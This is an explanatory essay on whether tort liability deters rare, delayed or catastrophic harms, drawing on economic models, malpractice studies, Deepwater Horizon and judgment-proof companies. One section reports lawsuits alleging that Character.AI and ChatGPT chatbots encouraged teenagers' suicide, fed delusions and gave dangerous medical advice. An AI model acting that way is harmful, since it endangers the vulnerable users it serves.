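# Can tort litigation deter harms that are rare, delayed or catastrophic?

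## How is the threat of a lawsuit supposed to make a company more careful?

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue over wrongs, called torts, for money or a court order. The victim brings the case and seeks a remedy from the person who injured her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) explains. A driver who runs down a pedestrian, a factory that fouls a neighbour's well and a drug maker whose product injures patients may all face such a suit. Tort law in this sense belongs to the legal systems that descend from English law, including those of the United States, Canada and Australia.

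Anyone who expects to pay for the harm they cause has a reason to prevent it. Economists and many lawyers therefore see tort law as a way to make people careful before anything goes wrong. The argument is clearest for harm that happens fairly often, appears immediately and costs no more than the defendant can pay. It is much less obvious for harm that is very unlikely, takes decades to appear, or costs more than anyone could pay.

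Besides deterring harm, tort law is meant to compensate people for their losses and to uphold corrective justice, the idea that whoever wrongs another person owes it to that person to put things right. Scholars have tended to read tort as serving either justice or economic efficiency, but *The Domain of Torts* argues from the case law that courts pursue fairness in some kinds of case and weigh victims' safety against public benefits in others. A tort system could do well on compensation and justice without deterring anyone, for example if companies never thought about lawsuits until they were first sued and then paid every victim in full.

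Compensation alone is a weak reason to keep the tort system, though, because the system is an expensive way to get money to victims. Several estimates put the legal and other running costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. The economist Steven Shavell therefore concludes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that if nobody needed an incentive to reduce risk, society would do better to drop liability and let ordinary insurance pay the victims.

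### What the claimant has to prove

Most accident suits allege negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than the law requires. The claimant has to establish that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, that the defendant breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law gives a remedy for that kind of injury. She must normally show that each of these is more likely than not.

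A claimant who wins usually receives compensatory damages, money meant to make up for her loss. In the United States, these cover out-of-pocket expenses, pain and suffering, and any future harm she can prove will occur, according to *Tort Law as an Environmental Policy Instrument* (Abelkop, 2014).

Under strict liability, the claimant must prove causation and damage but not breach, so the defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that courts keep this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives, and that negligence remains the dominant form of liability.

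Under either rule, a suit for damages works ex post, meaning that the court acts after the harm has happened. Safety rules, permits and insurance requirements work ex ante, before the harm. Abelkop gives the example of a noisy factory near houses. Zoning law is meant to keep them apart in advance, but if they end up side by side anyway, the neighbours can sue.

### The efficient level of care

The standard economic model looks at a single potential injurer, which can spend money to make an accident less likely. Let x be what it spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and L the loss if the accident happens. The cost to society as a whole, on average, is then

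x + p(x)L,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. Efficient care is the x that makes this sum smallest. More care always lowers p(x), but each further dollar lowers it by less, so there comes a point at which one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. Beyond that point extra safety costs more than it is worth. Efficient care therefore leaves some accidents in place, which people new to the subject sometimes find objectionable.

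Suppose a company runs a storage site with a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $10 million. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. A precaution costing $50,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.4%, and a second precaution costing another $50,000 a year would cut it to 0.2%.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Yearly chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
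| None | $0 | 1% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| First precaution | $50,000 | 0.4% | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| Both precautions | $100,000 | 0.2% | $20,000 | $120,000 |

Each precaution costs $50,000. The first prevents $60,000 of expected harm and the second prevents $20,000, so only the first is worth taking.

Without liability, the company bears none of the expected harm, so doing nothing is its cheapest option. Under strict liability, it pays the $10 million whenever the accident happens, and its yearly costs are those in the last column of the table. Without a court telling it what to install, the company buys the first precaution because that saves it $60,000 in expected damages, and it skips the second.

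A negligence rule leads the company to the same choice as strict liability. If a court would treat a site without the first precaution as negligent, a company that skips the precaution faces expected damages of $100,000 a year. A company that buys it spends $50,000 and owes nothing for the accidents that still occur. Buying the precaution saves the company $50,000, compared with only $10,000 under strict liability, so the negligence rule gives it a stronger incentive. The victims bear the remaining $40,000 of expected harm.

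J. P. Brown proved in 1973 that strict liability and negligence both lead to efficient care, and Shavell's 2005 survey sets out what each rule requires of courts. Under strict liability, the court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it must also find out how much care the company took and work out how much would have been efficient, which requires knowing how the probability of harm changes with the level of care. Courts will sometimes get this wrong, and companies that fear a mistaken finding may take too much care. If the negligence rule worked perfectly, courts would never find a company negligent, because every company would meet the standard. Real courts regularly make such findings, which is a sign of how far real conditions are from the model.

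### How much care, and how much of the activity

A company also decides how much of a risky activity to do. Economists call this the level of activity, as distinct from the level of care, and the two rules treat it differently.

Suppose the company is considering another storage site of the same kind, which would earn $70,000 a year before any spending on care or accidents. With the first precaution in place, the site would cost society $90,000 a year ($50,000 for care and $40,000 in expected harm), so it should not open. Under strict liability, the company would bear the full $90,000 and would not open the site. Under negligence, it would pay $50,000 for care, owe nothing for the harm, and open the site for a profit of $20,000 a year. A negligence rule can therefore leave an industry with too many sites even when each one is as safe as the law requires.

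Courts could in principle ask whether a defendant should have been running the site at all, but they rarely have the information to answer. Shavell extends the point to any conduct that is hard to write into a standard of care, such as research and development. This gap in negligence law grows with the expected harm that remains after due care, which supports strict liability for activities that stay dangerous however carefully a company conducts them.

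### When liability works better than regulation

This reasoning assumes that the company knows the risk, expects the victims to sue and expects to pay in full. When one of those assumptions fails, a government may do better to require the precaution directly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine which approach is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

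Liability often has an advantage over regulation because a company usually knows its own plant better than an official does. A regulator who cannot tell sites apart has to set one standard for all of them. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows that the best uniform standard is the level of care suited to a company posing the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. If a regulator required the $50,000 precaution even at sites where an accident would cost only $2 million, each of those sites would spend $50,000 to reduce expected accident losses by $12,000.

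The state sometimes knows more. The facts about how a pollutant harms people are much the same wherever a factory releases it. Dewees (1992) points out in *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation* that it is cheaper for one agency to gather these facts once than for the parties to gather them again in each new suit.

The companion model captures the second and third determinants in one expression. Let y be the company's assets and q the chance that it faces a suit after causing harm. It then minimises

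x + p(x) · q · min(L, y),

where min(L, y) is the smaller of the loss and the assets. If q is 1 and the company can pay the whole loss, this is the same as the social cost and care is efficient. If either falls short, the company takes too little care. Regulation does not depend on q or y in this way, since the company has to meet the standard whether or not anyone would later sue it.

A company may skip a worthwhile precaution even when most accidents lead to successful claims. Suppose that three out of four accidents at the storage site would do so. The precaution now saves the company three quarters of $60,000 in expected damages, or $45,000, but still costs $50,000, so the company does not buy it. The precaution breaks even when the chance of having to pay is five in six.

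One ordinary reason injurers escape suit is that suing can cost more than the victim lost. Shavell gives an example in which a harm of $100 is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which would cut the chance of harm to 1%. A suit would cost the victim $200, so no victim sues, the injurer spends nothing, and society loses the $100. If victims could commit themselves to suing, the injurer would spend the $1, and the expected total cost, including lawsuits, would be $4. Pollution that does a little damage to each of many people creates the same problem.

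Proof of causation is another obstacle. Dewees considers a discharge that provably raises the lung cancer rate in a population by a third. For every three people who would have had the disease anyway, there is now a fourth, and nobody can tell which of the four it is. Each has a 25% chance of being the polluter's victim. The traditional rule requires causation to be more likely than not, so none of them can recover damages, even though the polluter caused a quarter of the cases. Courts have loosened the rule in places, for instance by dividing liability among manufacturers according to market share, but Dewees found that this had not spread widely to environmental cases.

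The last factor is running costs, where liability has an advantage. A regulator checks companies' compliance every year, whether or not there has been an accident, whereas a court examines a company's precautions only after someone has been harmed. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that this makes negligence inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation. If the storage site has its precaution in place, a court would examine it about once in 250 years.

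Each suit is expensive when it does come. According to Shavell's 2005 survey, suits are worth having only if their expected legal costs are less than the benefit of deterrence after subtracting spending on care. The precaution yields a net gain of $10,000 a year, and the chance of an accident with it in place is 0.4%. Under strict liability, the legal costs of an accident would therefore have to stay below $2.5 million. If they matched the $10 million in damages, as the dollar-for-dollar estimates suggest they might, the threat of a suit would make the company careful but leave society worse off overall. A precaution with a larger net gain would pass the test easily.

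Taking the four determinants together, Shavell judged the existing division broadly sensible, with liability covering ordinary accidents and direct regulation covering serious hazards to health and the environment. In his companion model, the two often work best together. Regulation sets a minimum standard of care, which can be lower than it would need to be on its own, and liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If the chance of a suit or the company's assets are too low, liability no longer leads any company to exceed the minimum.

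### Catastrophic, delayed and rare harm

Catastrophic, delayed and rare harms are often discussed together, and sometimes one harm is all three, but these properties weaken different determinants of deterrence. A harm is *catastrophic* if the loss is more than the injurer could pay, *delayed* (or *latent*) if it appears long after the conduct that caused it, and *rare* if its chance of happening in any one year is very small, whatever its size or timing. A disease that strikes many workers thirty years after exposure is delayed but not rare. The collapse of a well-built warehouse roof may be rare without being catastrophic or delayed.

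A catastrophe can cause more harm than a company can pay for. The company can lose no more than its assets, so damages beyond that amount give it no further reason to be careful. This is called the judgment-proof problem, after Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Delay weakens the threat of a lawsuit mainly by making it more likely that the company will never be sued. By the time an illness appears, records and witnesses are gone, there are more possible causes to rule out, and the legal deadline for suing may have passed. Dewees lists delayed injury among the main reasons pollution victims seldom sue. Even when a company is certain to have to pay, it gives less weight to a payment that is decades away.

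Unlike delay or catastrophic scale, rarity makes no difference in theory. If every probability in the storage example is divided by a hundred, and the price of the precaution is too, the company faces the same choice, with $500 of care against $600 of expected damages. Rarity even gives liability an advantage on running costs, and *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* argues for that reason that tort is the more effective tool for very low-probability events.

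When accidents are rare, a company has little evidence about how likely they are or which precautions prevent them. An industry with a hundred sites and a 1% yearly risk at each has about one accident a year, and can compare the sites that took a precaution with those that did not. If the yearly risk at each site is one in ten thousand, the industry has about one accident a century. The company is then guessing at p(x), the probability of an accident given its level of care, and in Shavell's model a company that underestimates its risk takes too little care even if it would pay every claim in full. A regulator with better information could correct the mistake, but if the harm has never happened, the regulator may well be guessing too.

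## Does liability deter common harms, and does that carry over to rare ones?

Researchers can best test whether liability deters harm where accidents happen every day and a legislature has suddenly made suits easier or harder to win, so they have mostly studied workplaces, roads and hospitals. Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, reviewed this work sector by sector and separated two claims that earlier writers had conflated. He rejected the strong claim that tort law makes people as careful as the economic models predict, but accepted the moderate claim that it makes them noticeably more careful, though considerably less so than the models predict.

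His case against the strong claim rests on how much negligence persists despite liability, when in the standard model a negligence rule leaves almost none. A Harvard team examined the records of 31,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, when patients could sue for malpractice. It found that about four in every hundred had been injured by their treatment, one of those four through negligence.

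The evidence for the moderate claim varies in quality. In 1908 Congress expanded railways' liability to their injured workers, and one researcher credited the change with saving as many as 32,000 lives over 72 years. Quebec replaced lawsuits over car injuries with no-fault insurance, which pays victims regardless of who caused the crash. Two before-and-after studies found that fatal accidents then rose, one by 7% and the other by about 10%. The researcher who estimated 7% attributed the rise to more teenagers driving, because insurers had stopped charging them higher premiums at the same time. No-fault plans in American states still allowed lawsuits over serious injuries. Four studies of these plans found no increase in accidents or deaths, but a fifth found 18% more deaths under plans that barred a quarter of all claims.

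Companies' own explanations for changing their practices are weaker evidence, but they are specific about causes. In 1993 a St. Louis jury awarded $78 million against Domino's Pizza over a collision with one of its delivery drivers. The company then dropped its thirty-minute delivery guarantee and acknowledged that the verdict had influenced the decision.

### Malpractice reforms and a survey experiment

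The largest body of later research is on medicine, because many American states have capped the damages a patient can win for pain and suffering. If liability makes hospitals careful, a cap should make them less careful. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found this pattern. They compared the change in patient safety in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, including Texas and Florida, with the change over the same years in states without new caps. They measured safety by using hospital billing records to count avoidable injuries.

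An earlier version of the paper, which Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, used 26 comparison states. In that version, avoidable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the states with caps. The rise was gradual, and deaths did not visibly increase. Billing records miss many injuries, and Zabinski and Black conceded that some other change in the five states might have caused the increase.

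A study of military hospitals suggests that the threat of suit led doctors to do more without making patients safer. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over treatment in a military hospital, but their dependants can, and so can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, along with the closure of hospitals on military bases, which forced patients to go elsewhere, to estimate the effect of immunity from suit. They estimated that immunity cut inpatient spending by 5% and found no measurable harm to patients.

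Most other studies of caps have results closer to Frakes and Gruber's than to Zabinski and Black's. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than a hundred findings and concludes that caps on pain-and-suffering damages have generally not made patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in the answer, paid for the review. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a study can find no effect simply because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

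The theory predicts that liability will have only a weak effect in medicine. Engstrom cites figures that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six of those with a good claim receives nothing. Insurance pays most awards, and a doctor's premium seldom depends on her record. If victims of the storage site in the worked example sued only 2% of the time, the first precaution would save the company $1,200 a year in expected damages instead of $60,000, and the company would not buy it. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2014), Frakes and Jena add that courts largely judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do, which gives the profession little reason to improve on its customs. They found signs that practice responds more when the legal standard changes.

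Rubin and Shepherd found that the tort reforms of 1981 to 2000, which reduced liability, were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths outside traffic. They suggest that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper, so people buy more of them. This is consistent with the economic theory, since a company that pays too much in damages and legal costs can overprice or withdraw a product that saves lives.

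Experiments avoid the problem of states changing several things at once, but they are less realistic. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to do risky things, such as lending house guests a boat without life jackets. Some students read that there would be no legal consequences, some that they might face a criminal fine, some that they might have to pay for any injury, and some read nothing about the law. The threat of a fine made students less willing to take the risk, but the threat of a suit made little or no difference.

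John Goldberg, a tort scholar, objected in Jotwell that the students in the lawsuit group had also read that no laws or rules forbade the conduct. They may have taken this to mean that they could do it as long as they paid damages. Students' answers about an imagined weekend with guests are also a poor guide to how a company with a risk manager and a legal department would behave.

van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, looked across reviews of the statistical research and called the evidence inconclusive in every field but one, the liability of company directors to their shareholders. That is a fair verdict on the size of the effect. It does not count against Schwartz's moderate claim, which has its best support where an organisation pays its own claims and can see what caused them. Many large manufacturers and public agencies are in that position, and most doctors are not.

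### The suits over chatbots

Lawsuits over chatbots and vulnerable users are a current example of liability for a recurring harm. Several families sued Character.AI, which runs an app where people talk with AI characters, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to mental health crises and suicides among young people. Megan Garcia, a mother from Florida, filed one of the first suits, which also named Google and Character.AI's two founders.

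In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the ban would take effect by 25 November, that minors would meanwhile be limited to two hours a day at first, and that the company was introducing age checks. In January 2026 a court filing showed that the defendants had agreed to settle Garcia's case (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

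OpenAI is contesting similar claims about ChatGPT. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, says the chatbot acted as a "suicide coach". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has denied its products were responsible for his death and has said it is working with mental health professionals on stronger protections. In August 2026, while facing a series of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with additional safeguards.

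More suits followed in October, when eight state attorneys general and five sets of private claimants filed complaints against OpenAI within two days (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. Their examples include the products encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and feeding delusions. One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say ChatGPT had persuaded him over several months that life was suffering.

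Both companies changed their products after families sued them, but this does not show that the lawsuits caused the changes. Character.AI was also under growing pressure from lawmakers when it announced its ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). News of a teenager's death can drive away parents and business partners even if no one sues. A company may also have already been developing new safeguards.

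Better evidence would come from a comparison with similar chatbot companies that faced the same press and lawmakers but no suits, or from internal records of who approved each change and why. Domino's supplied evidence of the second kind when it acknowledged the verdict's influence. Even with such evidence, the effect of suits would be hard to separate from that of publicity and political pressure, because suits generate both. Schwartz makes this point about tort in general, noting that a suit can reveal facts that later influence customers and regulators.

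A change that follows a lawsuit may also fall short of efficient care. The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Still, conditions here suit deterrence fairly well because the harms recur, families learn of them soon, and the conversations often survive as evidence. A company that reads the complaints can learn which conversations go wrong and try to prevent the next case.

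### The same expected loss, a thousand times rarer

None of this research provides much evidence about very rare accidents. To isolate the effect of rarity, suppose the accident in the storage site example were a thousand times worse and a thousand times less likely, while the precaution still cost $50,000 a year.

| | Ordinary accident | Rare accident |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $10 million | $10 billion |
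| Yearly chance without the precaution | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Yearly chance with the precaution | 1 in 250 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Expected harm without it | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected harm with it | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected damages saved | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The company still buys the precaution if it could pay $10 billion and knows the odds, so rarity alone does not weaken deterrence. Few companies could pay that much, which is a separate problem, but even one that could would have trouble estimating the odds.

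The company will not buy the precaution if it thinks the precaution reduces the risk by less than five sixths of the true amount. Many people treat very small chances as zero. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people in a laboratory bid for insurance against losses of varying likelihood. When the loss was very unlikely, some bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss. A company that overestimated a risk in this way would take too much care rather than too little.

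Schwartz doubted that such findings apply to large organisations, which he thought should be reasonably competent at assessing their exposure to liability. That is plausible for a carmaker with thousands of claims on file, but less so for a company with none, because it has no records on which to base an assessment.

Even an industry with a hundred sites of the rare kind would average one accident about every thousand years without the precaution and every 2,500 years with it. The company would have to rely on engineering analysis to judge the precaution, and the quality of that analysis depends on how completely the analysts have listed what can go wrong.

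Schwartz's evidence suggests that companies respond more to liability they have incurred than to liability they anticipate. In a survey of chief executives from the late 1980s, 35% said their companies had made products safer in response to incurred liability, and 19% in response to anticipated liability. The figures for redesigning products were 33% and 13%. The gap is suggestive at best, because only about 270 of the 2,000 executives replied and companies without claims may have had less to fix.

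The risk manager of a supermarket chain told Schwartz that management often turned down his safety proposals when the main benefit was customers' goodwill. It usually approved them when he could point to a recent claim that the measure would have prevented, but no such claim exists for a disaster that has never happened.

A catastrophe at one company can deter others from taking similar risks, but only after it has happened. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies greatly improved how they stored hazardous materials. Schwartz cites researchers who attributed this partly to fear of massive liability and partly to new regulations, which were in part a response to Bhopal.

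Managers' careers are short compared with the time between rare accidents. The same supermarket chain charged each claim to the store where the accident happened and tied the store manager's bonus to the store's profit. This works for slips on fallen fruit, because a careless manager soon sees the cost. But a manager who ran the storage site for five years without the precaution would see a saving of $250,000 in the accounts every year. The chance of the ordinary accident happening during her time would be about 5%, and the chance of the rare one would be 1 in 20,000. If the rare one did happen, the damages would exceed any bonus she could lose. She therefore has almost no reason to buy the precaution, even though the company as a whole may have good reason to.

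Courts also have trouble judging rare accidents, at least under a negligence rule, because they must decide whether the company took enough care when the main thing they know is that the accident happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how this knowledge affects judgment. They asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood. They told others that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent in not paying for the precaution. Both groups otherwise got the same background information. About a quarter of the first group wanted the precaution, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent.

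This bias weakens deterrence less than one might expect. If a court would blame the company after any accident, however careful it had been, the company is in effect strictly liable. The precaution is still worth taking, though the company gets no credit in court for being careful.

A court may also make the opposite error, which is worse for safety, and excuse a company because the accident was so unlikely. Whether this is an error depends on what negligence means. On the economic view, known as the Hand formula after the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, the company is negligent in both versions of the storage site example. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* contrasts this with Kantian views of reasonable care. On one of these views, the test for any nontrivial harm is whether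 its probability exceeds a threshold of significance. A chance of 1 in 100,000 could easily fall below that threshold, however many people the accident would kill, and the company could then skip the precaution and owe nothing.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The explosion killed eleven workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP was large enough to pay for the damage, so the case comes close to testing how rarity alone affects deterrence. By 2018 BP put its total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up, compensation and penalties. That included a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states.

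The prospect of such a bill had not made the companies careful enough. The presidential commission's report, *Deep Water* (2011), concluded that the blowout was preventable and traced it to management failures at BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed decisions that had increased the risk, many of which saved time on a rig that cost BP roughly $1 million a day.

In one of them, BP sent home a team that was standing by to test the cement at the bottom of the well. Congressional investigators put the test's cost at about $128,000. That is worth spending to avoid a $65 billion loss if the test lowers the chance of disaster by as little as 1 in 500,000. The crew later misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed.

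There is little sign that anyone made this calculation and decided to gamble. The commission's chief counsel said during the inquiry that he had not seen anyone consciously choose money over safety. That fits neglect of a remote risk better than a deliberate bet. Everyone on the rig could easily see the hours saved, but not the chance of a blowout.

The rig's visible safety record was also good. On the day of the explosion, executives from BP and Transocean were visiting, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day's work. Such a record measures falls and crushed fingers, and has little to do with the chance of a blowout. A more relevant warning had come four months earlier, when another Transocean crew nearly lost control of a North Sea well in a similar way, but the commission found that the company had not passed the lesson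 on adequately. BP had also paid heavily for an explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005, and that was not enough to prevent a different kind of disaster five years later.

Deepwater Horizon shows that the threat of a lawsuit can fail to deter a company that is able to pay, but not how often this happens. The case is famous because precautions failed. If fear of liability led other operators to run the cement test and they avoided a disaster, there was no accident to report.

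The law had also weakened the threat of liability. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, though the operator still had to pay the full cost of cleanup. Such a cap would make no difference to the storage site's ordinary $10 million accident. For the $10 billion accident, it would cut what the precaution saves in expected damages from $60,000 a year to $450. The cap protects a careless operator only if it followed federal safety rules and was not grossly negligent, so BP could not have relied on it. BP waived the cap soon after the spill, and in 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent.

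## What happens when the harm is larger than the defendant can pay?

BP could pay for Deepwater Horizon, but many companies could not pay for the worst accident they might cause. A nightclub fire can cause more harm than the owner can pay for, and a drug with bad side effects can exhaust even a large manufacturer's assets. Shavell gives the nightclub and drug examples in his 1986 paper on the judgment-proof problem, where he analyzes how limited assets affect an injurer's care, choice of activities and demand for insurance.

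In Shavell's model, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Limited liability puts the owners of a company in the same position. If damages bankrupt the company, the owners lose their investment, but the victims normally cannot collect the rest from them.

### Which companies still buy the precaution

Suppose the company that runs the storage site has $2 million. Under strict liability, the $10 million accident costs it only $2 million. Its expected damages are $20,000 a year without the first precaution (1% of $2 million) and $8,000 with it (0.4%). The precaution would still prevent $60,000 of expected harm a year, but it saves the company only $12,000 and costs $50,000, so the company doesn't take it.

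How much would the company need to own before it bought the precaution? Let c be the yearly cost of the precaution, p₀ the chance of an accident without it, p₁ the chance with it, and y the company's assets, which are smaller than the loss. A risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about its average costs, buys the precaution under strict liability if

c ≤ (p₀ − p₁) · y, or y ≥ $50,000 / 0.006 ≈ $8.3 million.

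Under negligence, a company with the precaution owes nothing, so buying it removes all of the expected damages instead of three fifths of them. The condition becomes

c ≤ p₀ · y, or y ≥ $50,000 / 0.01 = $5 million.

Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, derive both thresholds in this form.

| Company's assets | Damages saved under strict liability | Buys it? | Damages saved under negligence | Buys it? |
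|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $12,000 | No | $20,000 | No |
| $6 million | $36,000 | No | $60,000 | Yes |
| $9 million | $54,000 | Yes | $90,000 | Yes |
| $10 million or more | $60,000 | Yes | $100,000 | Yes |

In Shavell's model, the injurer can spend any amount on care. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care rises gradually as assets increase. Under negligence, a poor injurer ignores the legal standard and behaves as it would under strict liability, but once its assets reach a certain level, still below the full loss, it meets the standard completely.

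This advantage of negligence depends partly on how courts treat causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that a careless injurer can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. That is true of four in ten accidents at a storage site without the precaution. If courts could identify those four, the careless company would pay for only the other six, and the threshold under negligence would rise to $8.3 million, the same as under strict liability. If nobody can tell the accidents apart, the victims win every time, because the chance that carelessness caused any given accident is 60%, which meets the "more likely than not" standard of proof. The threshold then stays at $5 million.

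Ganuza and Gomez (2004) show in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* that a court may get more care from a poor company by requiring less of it. Suppose a company with $4 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident if it is careless. Its expected damages are only $40,000 a year, so it will not spend $50,000 to meet the standard and takes no precautions. If the court instead accepts a $35,000 measure that cuts the chance of an accident to 0.6%, the company will pay for it, and the total cost to society falls from $100,000 to $95,000 a year. However, courts would have to set the standard according to the defendant's wealth, and a company could then qualify for a lower standard by keeping few assets.

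Limited assets also encourage too much risky activity. The second storage site described earlier would earn $70,000 a year before care and accidents, and cost society at least $90,000, so it should not open. A company with $2 million in assets would open it, skip the precaution, expect to pay $20,000 in damages and keep $50,000. Under strict liability, any company with less than $7 million would find the site profitable. The main advantage of strict liability over negligence was that it kept such sites closed, but that advantage disappears when the company has too few assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm.

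Angelova and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment. Participants earned money by doing a task, and some then chose whether to spend part of it on lowering the chance of an accident that would cost another participant money. They spent more on safety under either liability rule than under no liability. Whether they could pay for the whole loss made no difference, as the theory predicts when the injurer's assets stay above the threshold for taking care. The theory did not predict how many people would pay for safety when they faced no liability. People sitting in the same laboratory as their potential victim may well be more considerate than a company that will never meet its victims.

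### Why such companies buy little insurance

Liability insurance could in principle restore the company's incentives, because an insurer that charges for the risk makes the company pay for the full expected harm. But a company that could not pay in full has little reason to buy it. If the premium equalled the average payout, full cover for the storage site without the precaution would cost $100,000 a year. Without insurance, the company with $2 million expects to pay $20,000, so the other $80,000 of the premium would go towards losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Even if the insurer gave a discount for the precaution, the company would pay $90,000 in total, with $40,000 for the policy and $50,000 for the precaution.

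A company whose owners dislike risk might pay something extra for certainty. For a fixed chance p of an accident, Shavell shows that such an injurer buys no insurance if

(1 − p) · U(y) > U(y − pL),

where U is the utility the owner gets from wealth. The left side is the owner's position without insurance: she keeps everything unless there is an accident, and then has nothing, which counts as zero. On the right side she pays the fair premium pL and keeps the rest for certain. If U is the square root of wealth, a common textbook choice, an owner facing a 1% chance of a $10 million loss buys no insurance when her assets are below about $5 million and full insurance when they are above it. Under a negligence rule that courts apply without error, she never buys any, because it is cheaper to take due care and owe nothing.

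Insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. An insurer can check whether a utility has installed a safety device and set the premium accordingly. But if it cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the insured utility has less reason to train them than it had when its own assets were at stake. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main difficulty with making insurance compulsory.

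### Lowering the chance of an accident, or its size

Shavell's model assumes that care makes an accident less likely but does not change how much harm it does. That fits a pilot, whose care prevents crashes but does little to make a crash less deadly. Other precautions reduce the harm an accident does. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found that the effect of limited assets depends on the type of precaution. An injurer with limited assets that can control only the size of the harm takes either efficient care or none.

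Suppose the storage company could build a containment wall for $50,000 a year. The chance of an accident would stay at 1%, but the loss would fall from $10 million to $4 million. The wall prevents the same $60,000 of expected harm as the first precaution did. Under strict liability, a company with $6 million has a choice between two yearly bills:

- with the wall, $50,000 plus 1% of $4 million, which comes to $90,000
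- without the wall, 1% of everything it owns, which comes to $60,000

The company does not build the wall, even though it could have paid for the smaller accident in full. By skipping it, the company in effect chooses to be judgment-proof. According to Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, a company takes efficient care only if its assets at least equal the loss that remains with that care, plus the cost of the care divided by the chance of an accident. Here that is $4 million plus $5 million, so only a company with at least $9 million builds the wall.

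The effect is different again when an injurer can take separate precautions to prevent an accident and to limit its damage. A shipowner can buy navigation equipment to prevent a wreck and lifeboats to save people if there is one. An owner who leaves out the lifeboats stands to lose everything in a wreck, and may therefore spend more than the efficient amount on navigation. So a company may look very careful about preventing accidents while doing nothing to limit the damage from those that still happen.

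Being unable to pay also affects incentives differently from being unlikely to face a suit. As Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain, a low chance of suit reduces all damages in proportion, whereas limited assets cap them at a fixed amount. Suppose one company could pay in full but is sued after only one accident in five, while another is sued every time but has only $2 million. The precaution that makes accidents less likely would save each company $12,000 a year in expected damages. The wall would also save the first company $12,000 a year, but it would save the second nothing, since that company would pay $2 million per accident with or without it. Multiplying damages by five would correct the first company's incentives, but the second still could not pay more than $2 million.

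### Arranging to have little to lose

A company's owners can reduce the assets available to pay victims. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41%. An owner's main asset was the medallion, the licence to operate a cab, worth about $275,000. Owners of large fleets divided them among companies with two or three medallions each, and borrowed heavily against the medallions. Secured lenders collect before accident victims do, so victims who won in court often found little left. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a well-known case about a fleet divided in this way, the court had ruled that each company's lack of money was not by itself a reason to make the owner pay.

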